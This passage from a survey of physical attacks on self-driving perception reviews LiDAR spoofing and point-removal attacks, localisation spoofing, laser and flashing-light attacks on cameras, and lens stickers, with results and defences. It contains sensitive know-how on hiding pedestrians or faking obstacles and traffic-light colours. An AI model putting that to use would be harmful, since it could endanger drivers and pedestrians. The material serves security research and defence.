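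With improved equipment, the team first confirmed what earlier papers had only assumed about the VLP-16. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equipment could replace nearly all the points across 80 degrees of the view, about ten times the angle that Cao had managed. But *Revisiting LiDAR Spoofing Attack Capabilities against Object Detection*, an earlier version of the team's paper, reports that the key assumptions failed on the other eight sensors.

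Many LiDARs fire several lasers at once, which limits the shapes an attacker can form with false points. By the time the attacker's beam reaches the sensor, it is wider than the sensor itself, so every active receiver records the same false pulse, and the attacker cannot give each one a different distance. The VLP-16 fires one laser at a time, but *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists 8 simultaneous lasers for the larger VLS-128 and 32 for Ouster's OS1-32.

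Two other features matter more. Manufacturers introduced them mainly so that LiDARs on neighbouring cars would not disturb one another.

**Timing randomization** varies the moment at which the sensor fires, so an attacker who cannot predict the next pulse cannot control where a false point appears. If the sensor shifts each firing at random within a span of 200 nanoseconds, a false point meant to appear at 10 m could appear anywhere within a span of 30 m, and a false wall would break up into scattered points. Randomization does not affect a relay, which reacts to the sensor's pulse rather than predicting it, but a relay can only produce points farther away than the attacker.

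**Pulse fingerprinting** gives each measurement a simple code. Manufacturers have not published the details, but Sato's team observed that two sensors used a pair of pulses for each measurement and varied the gap between them. The sensor accepts an echo only if its gap matches that of the pair it just sent, so it rejects a single foreign pulse.

These features worked well against injection, and IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* reports that newer sensors effectively deterred false objects. They were less effective against removal. Sato's team developed a removal attack that needs no synchronization. It sends pulses much faster than the LiDAR does, so a foreign pulse arrives soon after the sensor starts detecting and competes with the true echo. Randomization doesn't help because the attacker does not need to know when the sensor fired.

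Fingerprinting resists this attack better, though not completely. A dense stream of pulses contains many different gaps, and some will match the sensor's code by accident. This happens more often as the attacker sends more pulses, until the attacking laser overheats and weakens. On Hesai's XT32 and AT128, which both use fingerprinting, the attack removed at most about 20 per cent of the points. On Livox's Mid-360, the code was too simple to stop the attack.

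A longer code would be harder to match by chance, but it would require more pulses per measurement. Sato and colleagues explain that more pulses mean more laser energy, which could harm people's eyes. Dividing the same energy among more pulses would shorten the sensor's range.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

For the 2025 paper, the team adapted the removal attack to fingerprinting sensors. The new version fires the laser only during the part of each scan in which the sensor faces the object to be hidden. The laser can cool between these periods, so it can fire pulses much more densely during them. The attacker needs some knowledge of the sensor's scanning pattern, so the attack is no longer fully black-box.

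Indoors, with the laser 2 m from the sensor, the attack removed all the points in a 20-degree sector on the AT128 and 96 per cent on the XT32. In a 60-degree sector, it removed 90 per cent on the AT128 and 38 per cent on the XT32. Outdoors, PointPillars failed to detect a car parked 12 m from the XT32 in 98 per cent of frames over 15 seconds.

In the main tests, a car with a LiDAR on its roof drove along a private road towards a pedestrian who stood 2 m to the side of the lane. The attacking laser was at the roadside 10 m beyond the pedestrian, so the beam had to hit the sensor from up to 110 m away. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h. The table compares the miss rates at 60 km/h with those in drives without an attack. The team used the original removal attack on the Livox Horizon and the adapted one on the AT128, which uses fingerprinting.

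| Distance from car to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attacked | AT128, no attack | AT128, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

With the Horizon, the detector found the pedestrian in every frame between 10 and 40 m when there was no attack, but missed the pedestrian in nearly every frame under attack. Sato and colleagues give the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 m, excluding reaction time, so the pedestrian stayed hidden until it was almost too late to stop. Higher speeds did not make the attack less effective. Fooling the detector completely was hard, however, because the attack had to remove about 95 per cent of the pedestrian's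 points.

Against the AT128, the attack clearly worked beyond 40 m. At 20 to 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian in half the frames with or without an attack, so the 50 per cent success rate there shows no effect. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success rate at this range to scans in which their equipment failed to register the sensor's light and so did not fire. A car at 60 km/h covers those 10 m in 0.6 seconds. At ten scans a second, a detector that finds the pedestrian in every other scan would give the car about three chances to start braking. The test therefore shows that fingerprinting does not guarantee protection at long range, but it does not show whether a car with this sensor would have hit anyone.

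The team also injected a false wall at 60 km/h. It used an older Velodyne sensor, the VLP-32c, because the attack only works on sensors with a fixed firing pattern. The LiDAR recorded about 1,000 false points on average when the wall was 20 to 30 m ahead. As with false road signs, a few successful frames may be enough, in this case to trigger hard braking.

In the high-speed tests, a person drove the car, and nothing reacted to the point cloud. To test how an automated vehicle would respond, the researchers installed the open-source driving software Autoware.ai on a small test vehicle with a VLP-32c LiDAR. The vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable model SUV when there was no attack, but drove into it during the removal attack. During the injection attack, it stopped in front of a wall that did not exist and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

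This was the first laser attack to succeed at the system level on a vehicle controlled by driving software, but the conditions were mild. The vehicle moved at 5 km/h in the removal test, to avoid damage, and at 15 km/h in the injection test, the most the site allowed. The tests took place at night with an older sensor. Autoware.ai detected objects with a simple rule that grouped neighbouring points, without a neural network. Sato and colleagues consider the same outcome very likely at higher speeds. Their results make that plausible for the Horizon, but no experiment has combined a newer sensor, a high speed and a self-driving vehicle.

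### Attacks on the vehicle's position

A vehicle can also use LiDAR to work out where it is. In scan matching, the software compares the latest point cloud with an earlier one or with a map and looks for the shift and rotation that best align them. If the walls ahead appear 1 m closer than before, the vehicle has probably moved 1 m forward.

False points can disturb this calculation, but points from real buildings, poles and trees usually outweigh them. Attacks therefore used to work mainly in places with few features. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduced a score for how vulnerable scan matching is to spoofing and described the first real-world attack on the self-positioning of a LiDAR-equipped robot over a long distance.

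In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata and colleagues made the attack work among buildings too. Earlier attacks injected a curved wall at a constant distance from the sensor, which pulls the estimated position in several directions, so the errors largely cancel out. The new method uses flat or L-shaped walls, whose errors all point the same way. It also moves the wall steadily towards or away from the sensor, so that the software attributes part of the wall's motion to the vehicle. The wall can move only slightly between scans because the software discards points that have jumped too far.

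In simulation, the team placed the attacker at 100 positions along each of three recorded routes and tested three positioning programs. It counted an attack as successful if the position error reached 3 m, ten times the sideways shift that can take a car out of its lane on a local road. Attacks using the old wall succeeded in 22.8 per cent of cases, and those using the new method succeeded in 87.2 per cent.

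In an indoor physical test, again with a VLP-16 sensor, the attack had a success rate of nearly 100 per cent. The team calculated that rate from 100 computer runs per recording, each with different random starting values, not from 100 separate attacks. Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that timing randomization or pulse fingerprinting may limit the method, since it needs a predictable firing pattern.

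They also propose a defence that uses equipment most vehicles already have. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation inside the vehicle, and wheel sensors measure its speed. A roadside laser cannot reach either. The defence compares their readings with the motion that the LiDAR reports:

$$D = w_{\text{ori}}\, E_{\text{orientation}} + w_{\text{speed}}\, E_{\text{speed}}$$

The two *E* terms measure the disagreement in direction and speed, and the weights *w* set how much each counts. If *D* exceeds a threshold, the system ignores the LiDAR position and uses only the inertial and wheel readings. After the attack, it restarts the positioning program from the last estimated position.

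In simulated attacks, 96 per cent of the alarms were correct and the method caught 97 per cent of the errors. The weights came from training on a different course, but the researchers say choosing them for an unknown route remains difficult. Inertial estimates also drift as small errors add up, so they are only useful for a limited time.

### Recovering the scene from a jammed sensor

An inertial check can keep a vehicle on course, but detecting a pedestrian whom the laser has erased from the point cloud requires recovering the true echoes. This seemed impossible because a jammed point cloud looks like random noise, and filtering out isolated points removes some of the noise without restoring any objects.

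Yoshida's group worked with the full waveform, the record of how the strength of the incoming light changes over time. A LiDAR records this waveform for each measurement, then keeps only the peak. When the sensor is jammed, the true echo is still in the waveform, hidden among stronger pulses.

The group's network, PULSAR-Net, uses the simultaneous firing that also makes attacks harder. Receivers that listen at the same time all record the same attack pulses, but each records a different true echo because its own laser has hit a different spot. The network marks and erases pulses that look like an attack, and the system then calculates the distance from the highest remaining peak. Subtracting the average of the waveforms is a simpler way to use this difference, but it recovered less than half of the points in simulated attacks, while the network recovered 83 to 90 per cent.

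The researchers then jammed a real LiDAR, which they had developed with a large manufacturer to output its waveforms. They had trained the network only on simulated attacks. With the best of three detectors, the system found 92 per cent of the erased vehicles in stationary scenes and 73 per cent while driving at up to 30.5 km/h. In the stationary scenes, detection was about as accurate as without jamming. The driving tests had no matching runs without an attack, so some of the vehicles missed while driving may have been hard to detect anyway.

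Most LiDARs on sale do not give access to their waveforms, so the manufacturer has to provide this defence. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting laser attacks with a method that also analyses the raw signal, so it has the same limitation. PULSAR-Net was evaluated against the original removal attack, and it is unknown how well it would work against pulses designed to resemble true echoes.

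### Do better detectors resist better?

The detectors in most of these studies are several years old. ATLAS, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, applies simulated laser attacks to nine newer ones, using 195 drives from Waymo's public data. For injection, it adds recorded points of real cars to the scene. For removal, it deletes points at the rates that Sato's team measured on the AT128. The table shows five of the nine, with the strongest form of injection from a fixed place and removal across 60 degrees:

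| Detector | Scans used at once | Accuracy without attack (mAP) | False car accepted | Real car missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more accurate detectors are less vulnerable to removal attacks but more vulnerable to injection attacks. They suspect the weakness to injection comes from a common training method, which adds examples by pasting cars copied from other recordings into a scene. An injected car looks much like a pasted one, which the detector has been trained to recognize as a car.

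The figures could also reflect how many scans each detector uses. DSVT is almost as accurate as MSF-8f, but its results are closer to CenterPoint's, and the clearest division is between detectors that use one scan and those that use several. The scoring may contribute to the pattern too. A false car counts as accepted only if the detector's box matches it closely, which tends to raise the count for detectors that draw precise boxes, and the miss rates include cars that a weaker detector would have missed without an attack.

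When the attack was assumed to remove every point in a sector 20 degrees wide, all nine detectors missed the target at least 94 per cent of the time. Using earlier scans helped little because the detectors relied mostly on the latest one. CenterPoint-4f's miss rate rose from 0 to about 47 per cent with the first attacked scan. It fell from about 90 to 15 per cent with the first clean scan, although three of its four scans were still corrupted.

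Everything in ATLAS is simulated, and Zhang and colleagues leave tests with real lasers to future work. The injection tests also assume an attacker can shape 500 to 1,000 points at will, which the measurements on newer sensors contradict. The assumptions behind the removal tests are better supported.

### Beam, target and sensor

Unlike sticking tape on the LiDAR, a laser attack requires no access to the vehicle, and its infrared light is invisible to people. But the attack works only while the beam reaches the sensor, so a passing lorry, a bend or a parked car can interrupt it and let the LiDAR measure normally again. Sato's team assumed a straight, flat road and a sensor at a known height.

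The attacker also has to keep the beam on a small moving target. At 100 m, a slight aiming error can make the beam miss by several metres. Earlier studies tracked the LiDAR with cameras, which could find it only within about 5 m, so they tested only at short range. The 2025 system followed a car at 60 km/h, but it was a purpose-built research device tested on a closed road with no other cars.

Results for one type of LiDAR may not hold for another. The Horizon lacks the fixed pattern that lets an attacker create a false wall on a VLP-32c, and pulses that erase a pedestrian from a Horizon's view barely affect an AT128 unless the attacker adapts them. A roadside attacker would therefore have to know which LiDAR an approaching car carries. If the car carries several with overlapping views, as Shin's team suggested, the attacker would have to mislead each one whose view includes the object. Hallyburton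 and Pajic regard the need to aim and time the pulses and keep them constantly on the sensor as the main weakness of laser attacks on moving vehicles. To avoid this need, they study malware hidden inside the LiDAR.

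## Lasers and other light aimed at cameras

A laser misleads a LiDAR by giving it false distances. A camera measures brightness and colour instead, so light that an attacker adds changes the picture itself. It can do so in three ways:

- The attacker lights up an object that the camera sees, such as a road sign.
- The attacker shines light directly into the lens and leaves the scene unchanged.
- The attacker puts up a pattern in advance that misleads the model only under a particular light.

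The simplest attack with light is to blind the camera by driving its pixels to their maximum value. If the vehicle's map shows a traffic light that the camera fails to detect, the software can slow the vehicle down. Causing an error of the attacker's choice is harder, because the image has to stay normal enough for the software to keep using it.

### Light cast on signs and roads

In 2021 Duan and colleagues used a laser beam to make an image classifier mislabel objects. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Laser Spot*, replaced the beam with a group of small spots. Their program needed only the classifier's scores. It tried many arrangements of spots, dropped the least effective, and combined and varied the rest. Both teams attacked ResNet50, a classifier from 2015, and Hu's paper gives the results side by side:

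| Test | Laser beam | Laser spots |
|---|---|---|
| Digital images mislabelled | 95.1% | 75.8% |
| Average number of trial images needed | 834 | 238 |
| Photographs mislabelled indoors | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs mislabelled outdoors, from straight ahead | 77.4% | 80.6% |

The outdoor success rates differ by only three percentage points, although Hu and colleagues call the spots significantly more robust in the physical world. The published percentages are consistent with 36 photographs of a stop sign from each angle, so the difference would be about one photograph. From 45 degrees, the success rate fell to 41.7 per cent.

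In the digital tests, the classifier often labelled the altered pictures "hair slide". The researchers found that many hair slides in its training photographs had shiny plastic crystals, which resemble laser spots. All the straight-ahead photographs that fooled ResNet50 also fooled DenseNet, but only about 10 per cent of them fooled Inception-v3. As with the first stop-sign stickers, the models did not have to find the sign.

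Projectors can cast whole images. Gupta and Passerone describe "phantom" attacks, in which an electronic display shows a false pedestrian, vehicle or speed limit and causes a car to brake hard or drive too fast. These are appearing attacks that use ordinary pictures, so the attacker doesn't have to compute a pattern. A brief display might be enough to fool a car that memorises signs.

A laser can also light up a traffic light, because reflectors inside the housing scatter the beam. This can change the signal that a camera records. In *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested such an attack on the recognition models in the driving systems Apollo and Autoware. They tested only whether the models could identify a light's colour, not whether they could detect the light.

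### Daylight and infrared filters

Projected light adds to the light already on a surface, so it has less effect on a brightly lit surface than on a dim one. If a projector adds 500 lux to part of a sign on a street lit to 10 lux at night, that part becomes 51 times as bright. On the sunny car park roof where Wang's team tested altered signs, at 25,000 lux or more, the same projector would make it at most 2 per cent brighter.

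Hu and colleagues say that earlier light attacks fail completely in well-lit daytime scenes and that theirs was the first to work by day. Laser spots have an advantage in daylight because they concentrate their light on a small area. Gupta and Passerone describe a test in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier identified it as an 80 km/h sign. Another group used shadows instead of added light.

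People cannot see infrared light, but the silicon in camera sensors responds to wavelengths slightly longer than the visible range. If an attacker shines an infrared laser on a sign, a camera without a suitable filter records a bright mark where a driver sees an ordinary sign. In laboratory tests on stop signs and speed-limit signs, researchers reported a 100 per cent success rate against common sign-recognition networks. Sunlight is much stronger than laboratory light and contains a lot of infrared, so the mark may stand out less in daylight.

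Most colour cameras have a filter that blocks infrared light, which would otherwise distort their colours. The filter also blocks most of an attacker's infrared light. Cameras designed to work in the dark may lack the filter or move it aside at night, when ambient light would also interfere least with the attack.

### The rolling shutter

Light sent into the lens could tint or whiten the whole picture. To change only part of it, attackers exploit the rolling shutter found in most digital cameras, which is cheaper than a global shutter. A global shutter exposes all rows of pixels at the same time, while a rolling shutter starts and ends the exposure of each row slightly later than that of the row above. A brief flash therefore reaches only the rows exposed at that moment and leaves a horizontal stripe.

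Suppose a camera starts exposing its 1,000 rows one after another over 20 milliseconds, and a flash lasts 1 millisecond. If each row's exposure also lasts 1 millisecond, about 100 rows record some of the flash. If each exposure lasts 10 milliseconds, about 550 rows do, and the resulting stripe covers more than half the picture.

*Invisible Perturbations* (2021) applies the same effect to objects by lighting them with a rapidly changing lamp, which produces stripes in the camera's image. It lists long exposures as one of its limits. The stripes also move when the lamp is not synchronised with the camera, which can make the attack fail. The attacker has fewer designs to choose from than with a sticker, because the stripes are translucent and come in a limited set of colours. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) presents GhostStripe, which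 uses light-emitting diodes in a similar way against sign recognition. The flicker is too fast for people to see.

### False colours at a traffic light

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rolling Colors*, sent laser light into the lens to make a red traffic light look green to the recognition software, or a green one red. Each pixel of a colour camera sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so a red laser mainly raises the red values. The team modelled the effect on each colour as

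$$X_{\text{attacked}} = \min\big(X_{\text{original}} + I\, f_X(\lambda),\; 255\big), \qquad X \in \{R, G, B\}$$

*X* is a pixel's red, green or blue value, and 255 is its maximum. *I* is the strength of the laser light, and *f<sub>X</sub>*(λ) is how strongly the sensor responds in that colour to the laser's wavelength λ.

The formula shows the difference between steering and blinding. An unlit red lamp might appear in the image as dark grey pixels with values (30, 30, 30). If a red laser adds 180 to the red value and 18 each to green and blue, the pixels become (210, 48, 48) and the lamp looks lit. If the laser light is fifteen times as strong, all three values reach the maximum of 255 and the lamp looks white.

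The detector also still has to recognise the traffic light behind the stripe. When the stripe crossed only part of the traffic light, it broke up the outline and the detector's confidence fell sharply. A stripe that covered the whole traffic light barely affected detection unless it was very wide, in which case the detector missed the traffic light altogether.

Yan and colleagues tested five cameras with a real traffic light on a closed rooftop. They used two recognition systems, one from Apollo and one developed for a competition run by the company Nexar. The figures are shares of the test positions, and the last column is for a camera sensor that the team believed Tesla used:

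| Result | Apollo, five cameras | Nexar, five cameras | Tesla-type sensor, both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light read as green | 20.3% | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| Red light missed | 32.7% | 48.0% | 17.1% |
| Green light read as red | 41.9% | 65.9% | 86.3% |
| Green light missed | 36.5% | 32.7% | 11.3% |

When the light was red, the attack hid the signal more often than made it look green. The attack was therefore less reliable at changing red to green, the more dangerous of the two colour changes, than at changing green to red.

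The team then tested the attack on a moving car. With the laser inside the car, so that it always reached the lens, the attack fooled Apollo over consecutive frames in 23 of 27 drives, for at most just over a second. In a more realistic test, a person at the roadside aimed the laser by hand from 40 to 80 m away while the car moved at up to 20 km/h. The beam stayed on the camera in 77 of 88 trials. The software read red as green in 16 of 38 trials and green as red in 9 of 50. The rooftop test found the opposite order, so it is uncertain which change is easier on a road.

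An attacker cannot see the camera's picture, so cannot know where the stripe will fall. Yan and colleagues suggest that a stripe drifting slowly through the picture would cover the traffic light for a few seconds, wherever it started. The attacker must still know how many pictures the camera takes per second, which varies between camera models.

Yan and colleagues estimated the effect on driving by replaying their best results as the colour of a traffic light in a simulator. The simulated car, driven by Apollo, began to brake or move off less than half a second after the colour changed. In some runs it drove through a red light into other traffic or stopped in the middle of the intersection. The experiments did not show a real car responding to the laser, and Yan and colleagues warn that the beam could injure the eyes of people in the car.

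### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which merges short and long exposures of the same scene. The short exposures keep detail in bright areas and the long ones in dark areas, which helps a vehicle's camera at a tunnel exit, for instance. HDR relies on the light staying the same across the exposures.

Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke that assumption with a flashing lamp. In slightly simplified form, the camera's output is

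$$I_{\text{attacked}} = \mathcal{H}\big(X_1 + Q_1,\, \ldots,\, X_n + Q_n\big)$$

where *X*<sub>1</sub> to *X<sub>n</sub>* are the separate exposures, *Q*<sub>1</sub> to *Q<sub>n</sub>* are the amounts of light that the lamp adds to them, and 𝓗 is the camera's merging software.

If one exposure lasts ten times as long as another, a steady lamp adds ten times as much light to the longer one, and the software can allow for this. A flash that falls only within the long exposure adds nothing to the short one, so the two exposures give different measures of the scene's brightness. Some cameras then produced a darker picture, even though the flash had added light.

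The researchers compared their attack with a steady light of the same measured brightness and with random flashing. The table shows the share of frames that were at least 80 per cent darker than in the comparison:

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro (security camera) | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
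| Raspberry Pi HQ, not merging exposures | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Three other cameras | 0% | 0% |

The attack made the Wyze camera switch on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as it would in the dark, in all ten trials. Neither comparison light did this. Some of the other cameras mostly produced brighter pictures, so an attacker could not count on a particular effect.

The Raspberry Pi HQ camera was not merging exposures, but between 27 and 30 per cent of its frames became at least 50 per cent darker. Flashing light can therefore disturb a camera without HDR, and the merging of exposures explains only part of the results.

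The attack needs darkness and a short distance. In simulation, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 m and never exceeded about 8 per cent by day. With the iPhone, the typical change in brightness fell from 60 levels in darkness to 6 at 27 lux, which is dimmer than an ordinary living room.

Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, in a parked car with the lamp 3 m in front of it. OpenPilot normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but during the attack it showed neither. The area around a traffic cone became at least 50 per cent darker in 23 per cent of frames, while a pedestrian and a road sign became brighter and partly disappeared in glare.

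These trials compared the flashing lamp only with a lamp that was off. A steady bright light 3 m from the camera might also have removed the path from the display. The researchers do not claim that object detection or vehicle control failed, and the car never moved.

### A patch that waits for light

An ordinary adversarial patch affects every vehicle with a vulnerable model, so someone is likely to notice repeated errors at the same place, and a vehicle with good defences may report the patch. A pattern that works only under a particular light avoids much of this risk. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches that mislead sign recognition at night, when a car's headlights shine on them, but not by day. Because each approaching car supplies the light, the attacker still cannot choose the victim.

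TPatch, a patch that Zhu and colleagues presented in 2023, let the attacker choose which car to target and when. It misled the model only when sound waves disturbed the camera's image stabiliser and distorted the picture. The sound source had to be within about 7 m of the car. *L-HAWK*, a paper by Liu, Liu and colleagues for the 2025 NDSS conference, replaced the sound with a laser. When the attacker points the laser at the chosen car's camera, the beam produces a coloured stripe in the image, as in *Rolling Colors*. The patch misleads the model only when the stripe covers it, so other cars that pass the same patch behave normally.

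The patch and the stripe have to work together, so the researchers computed them jointly:

$$\min_{\delta,\,t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\big[\alpha\,\ell_{\text{attack}}(x, \delta, t+\eta) + \beta\,\ell_{\text{benign}}(x, \delta)\big]$$

- *x* is a picture of a scene, δ is the patch and *t* is the stripe.
- η is the irregular noise that the laser adds to the stripe.
- ℓ<sub>attack</sub> is small when the model makes the wanted error with the stripe present.
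- ℓ<sub>benign</sub> is small when the model answers normally without the stripe.
- α and β set how much each goal counts.

The full objective also penalises unprintable colours, abrupt colour changes and an unnatural appearance. The program alternates between improving the patch for a range of stripes and improving the stripe for the current patch.

The noise η mattered most. Laser light scatters inside a lens and covers the stripe with speckles and ripples. Liu and colleagues found that this noise changes with the angle of the beam and looks different from the simple random distributions Yan's team had used to imitate it. To measure it, they averaged several camera frames with the laser and several without it, which cancels most of the sensor's own random noise, and took the difference between the two averages. They could then use the measured noise to compute a patch against realistic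 stripes.

The digital tests covered four kinds of attack. A success required a normal result without the stripe and the wanted error with it:

| Attack | Patch computed alone | Patch and stripe together | With measured noise as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding an object | 10.7% | 36.9% | 97.6% |
| Creating a false object | 0.5% | 25.1% | 95.5% |
| Making a detector mistake one object for another | 14.4% | 42.8% | 99.6% |
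| Changing a classifier's answer | 35.1% | 62.3% | 85.0% |
| Average | 15.2% | 41.8% | 94.4% |

Using measured noise raised the average from 41.8 to 94.4 per cent. The test pictures also contained noise, probably of the same measured kind, which would favour the patches computed with it. The result still shows that a light attack can fail badly when its simulation leaves out the lens.

### L-HAWK outdoors

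In stationary tests, the researchers filmed printed patches, 60 cm on each side, with four cameras and ran three detectors on the videos. They report average success rates of 99.8 per cent for hiding an object, 88.4 per cent for creating a false one and 90.3 per cent for changing one object into another. These averages include videos without laser light, where success meant that the patch had no effect. With the laser on, the average success rates were 99.6, 79.0 and 84.4 per cent. The attack that created false objects was weakest on an iPhone, where its success rate against one of the detectors was 23.3 per cent.

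For the moving test, a car drove towards the patch at 5 km/h, starting 15 m away. The laser was about 50 m from the car. The table gives averages for three detectors, each attacked with patches designed for it. It shows the share of successful frames in the best stretch of a video of about 300 frames:

| Attack | Best 50 frames in a row | Best 150 frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 100% | 98% |
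| Creating a false object | 83% | 44% |
| Changing one object into another | 69% | 34% |

The paper's best-known result, a 91.9 per cent success rate at 50 m, combines hiding and creating attacks over the best 50 frames. The 50 m is the distance from the laser to the car. The patch was never more than 15 m away, and in stationary tests it had almost no effect beyond 12 m because it covered too few pixels.

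Twelve metres is only about the braking distance from 50 km/h, and a detector could recognise a real stop sign long before the patch could hide it. Creating a false sign may therefore be the more serious use, especially against a car that memorises signs.

The attack succeeded in fewer frames as the car's speed rose from 10 to 50 km/h. The success rate fell from 100 to 84 per cent for hiding an object, from 85 to 52 per cent for creating a false one, and from 69 to 32 per cent for making one object appear as another. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of keeping the laser aimed at a faster car.

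The green stripe alone may account for part of the hiding effect. The researchers say it destroyed much of the red that detectors use to recognise stop signs. Patches that create false objects depend more on the computed pattern, and they transferred less well to other detectors. In the moving test, the ones designed for YOLO v3 or YOLO v5 never worked on Faster R-CNN.

The attack still worked at 2,237 lux, the brightest condition tested. Liu and colleagues call this daytime, but the sunny car park roof was more than ten times as bright. The only test in which a machine acted on the false detections used a small robot programmed to stop at stop signs. The attacks succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on average, but this is weak evidence of how they would work against a car's software or at a car's speed.

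### Countermeasures

The defence against light projected onto objects depends on the kind of light. An infrared filter works against invisible marks on signs but not against visible projections, and it reduces the light available to a night camera. If a pedestrian is projected onto a road or screen, LiDAR measures only the surface, so a vehicle that compares LiDAR and camera data could reject the false detection. LiDAR is much less help with a false speed limit or traffic-light colour, because these consist entirely of colour and markings.

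Stripes require a predictable shutter, so Yan and colleagues propose two ways to randomize it. If the camera exposed its rows in random order, a flash would leave scattered lines across the picture instead of a solid stripe. If it began each picture at a random row, the stripe would move between pictures and cover the traffic light only occasionally. The team simulated only the first change, which would probably also make the edges of moving objects ragged, since neighbouring rows would record them at different times.

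A global shutter would prevent stripes because a flash would tint every row equally. An attacker could still blind the camera or shift the colours of the whole picture. Wide stripes badly affected detection, so a flash across the whole picture would more often hide a traffic light than change its apparent colour.

For HDR cameras, Domeke and colleagues propose comparing the exposures before merging them and leaving out one that disagrees with the others. In 756 simulated night scenes, their program found the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median brightness error fell from 60.5 to 12.6 per cent. The simulated attack altered only the longest of three exposures, which made it easier to find, and an ordinary sudden change of light might also trigger a rejection. The unoptimised program took 109 milliseconds per picture, but a camera recording 30 frames a second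 has only 33 milliseconds for each. Sensors that capture bright and dark detail at the same moment avoid this attack because they leave no gap between exposures.

The shutter changes should also stop L-HAWK, which needs the laser's stripe to fall in the right place. Three programs for detecting adversarial patches, including PatchCleanser, detected the patch in 99 to 100 per cent of cases with the stripe and in less than 5 per cent without it. Scanning signs in advance would therefore miss nearly all these patches. The targeted car would have to run the check as it drives, which is hard with a method as slow as PatchCleanser.

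Adversarial training reduced the L-HAWK attack's success rate from 94.4 to 41.6 per cent, but it also lowered the detector's mean average precision on ordinary images from 45.4 to 34.5. Altering each image before detection did worse on both measures, leaving the attack's success rate at 68.6 per cent and the detector's mean average precision at 28.8.

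## Stickers and films placed on the sensor

A sticker on a camera lens keeps working after the attacker has left, unlike a beam of light. It can affect one car at every stop sign that car passes, whereas a sticker on a stop sign affects every vulnerable car that passes that sign. However, the attacker loses nearly all control over detail, because a camera focused on the road blurs anything on its own lens.

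### Why a dot becomes a soft spot

Light from each point on a distant sign reaches the whole front of the lens, which focuses it onto a single pixel. A small dot on the lens blocks only part of that light, so the pixel becomes darker or tinted but still shows the sign.

If the bundle of light that reaches a pixel is 2 mm wide where it crosses the glass, a black dot 1 mm wide blocks at most a quarter of that light, and a dot half as wide blocks at most a sixteenth. The bundles for neighbouring pixels overlap, so the dot darkens many pixels, producing a blurred spot in the image that fades towards its edge.

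Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed smaller and smaller dots and found that, below a certain size, the spot in the picture stopped shrinking and only became more transparent. A sticker on the lens therefore cannot produce the fine, high-contrast detail of most adversarial patches, and the attacker is limited to a few soft, translucent spots.

### The model of a blurred dot

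Li and colleagues described each spot as a blend of the original picture with one colour:

$$x'(i,j) = \big(1 - \alpha(i,j)\big)\, x(i,j) + \alpha(i,j)\, \gamma, \qquad \alpha(i,j) = \alpha_{\max}\, e^{-d(i,j)^{\beta}}$$

- *x(i,j)* is the pixel in row *i* and column *j* without the sticker, and *x′(i,j)* is the same pixel with it.
- γ is the colour of the spot.
- α is the spot's opacity at that pixel, and α<sub>max</sub> is its opacity at the centre.
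- *d* is the squared distance from the spot's centre divided by *r*², where *r* is the spot's radius.
- β sets how sharply the spot ends. A large value gives a hard edge and a small one a gradual fade.

For example, a black spot with α<sub>max</sub> = 0.3 and β = 1 reduces the brightness of a pale area from 0.8 to 0.56 at the centre of the spot and to about 0.71 at a distance *r* from the centre. At twice that distance, the brightness is almost unchanged. For a sticker with several dots, the program applies the formula once for each dot.

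The attacker can't choose most values in this formula, because the lens and the printer largely determine them. The researchers therefore began by photographing a scene twice with a fixed camera, once normally and once with a printed dot in front of the lens. A program then adjusted the formula until the clean photograph with a simulated dot looked as similar as possible to the photograph with the real one. It measured the likeness with structural similarity, a standard score for comparing two pictures.

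The team did this for 50 dots in 50 colours and settled on a single opacity, radius and fade for all of them. It also measured how each printed colour changed when seen through the camera. The attacks on stop signs had penalised unprintable colours during the computation, whereas this method considers only spots that the researchers could produce. L-HAWK later used measurements similarly, computing patches against recorded laser noise.

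Only the position and colour of each dot could still vary. For one dot at a time, the program tried every position on a grid of 45 by 45 points in each of ten colours, or 20,250 options, and kept the best. It went through all the dots repeatedly until the result stopped improving, then used the gradient to fine-tune the positions. Following the gradient from a random start works badly here, because a small shift of a badly placed dot may make no useful difference.

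For each attack, the program chose the dots that worked best on average over many photographs of one kind of object, such as computer keyboards. The goal was a single sticker that would make the classifier give all of them the same wrong label.

### Results with printed stickers

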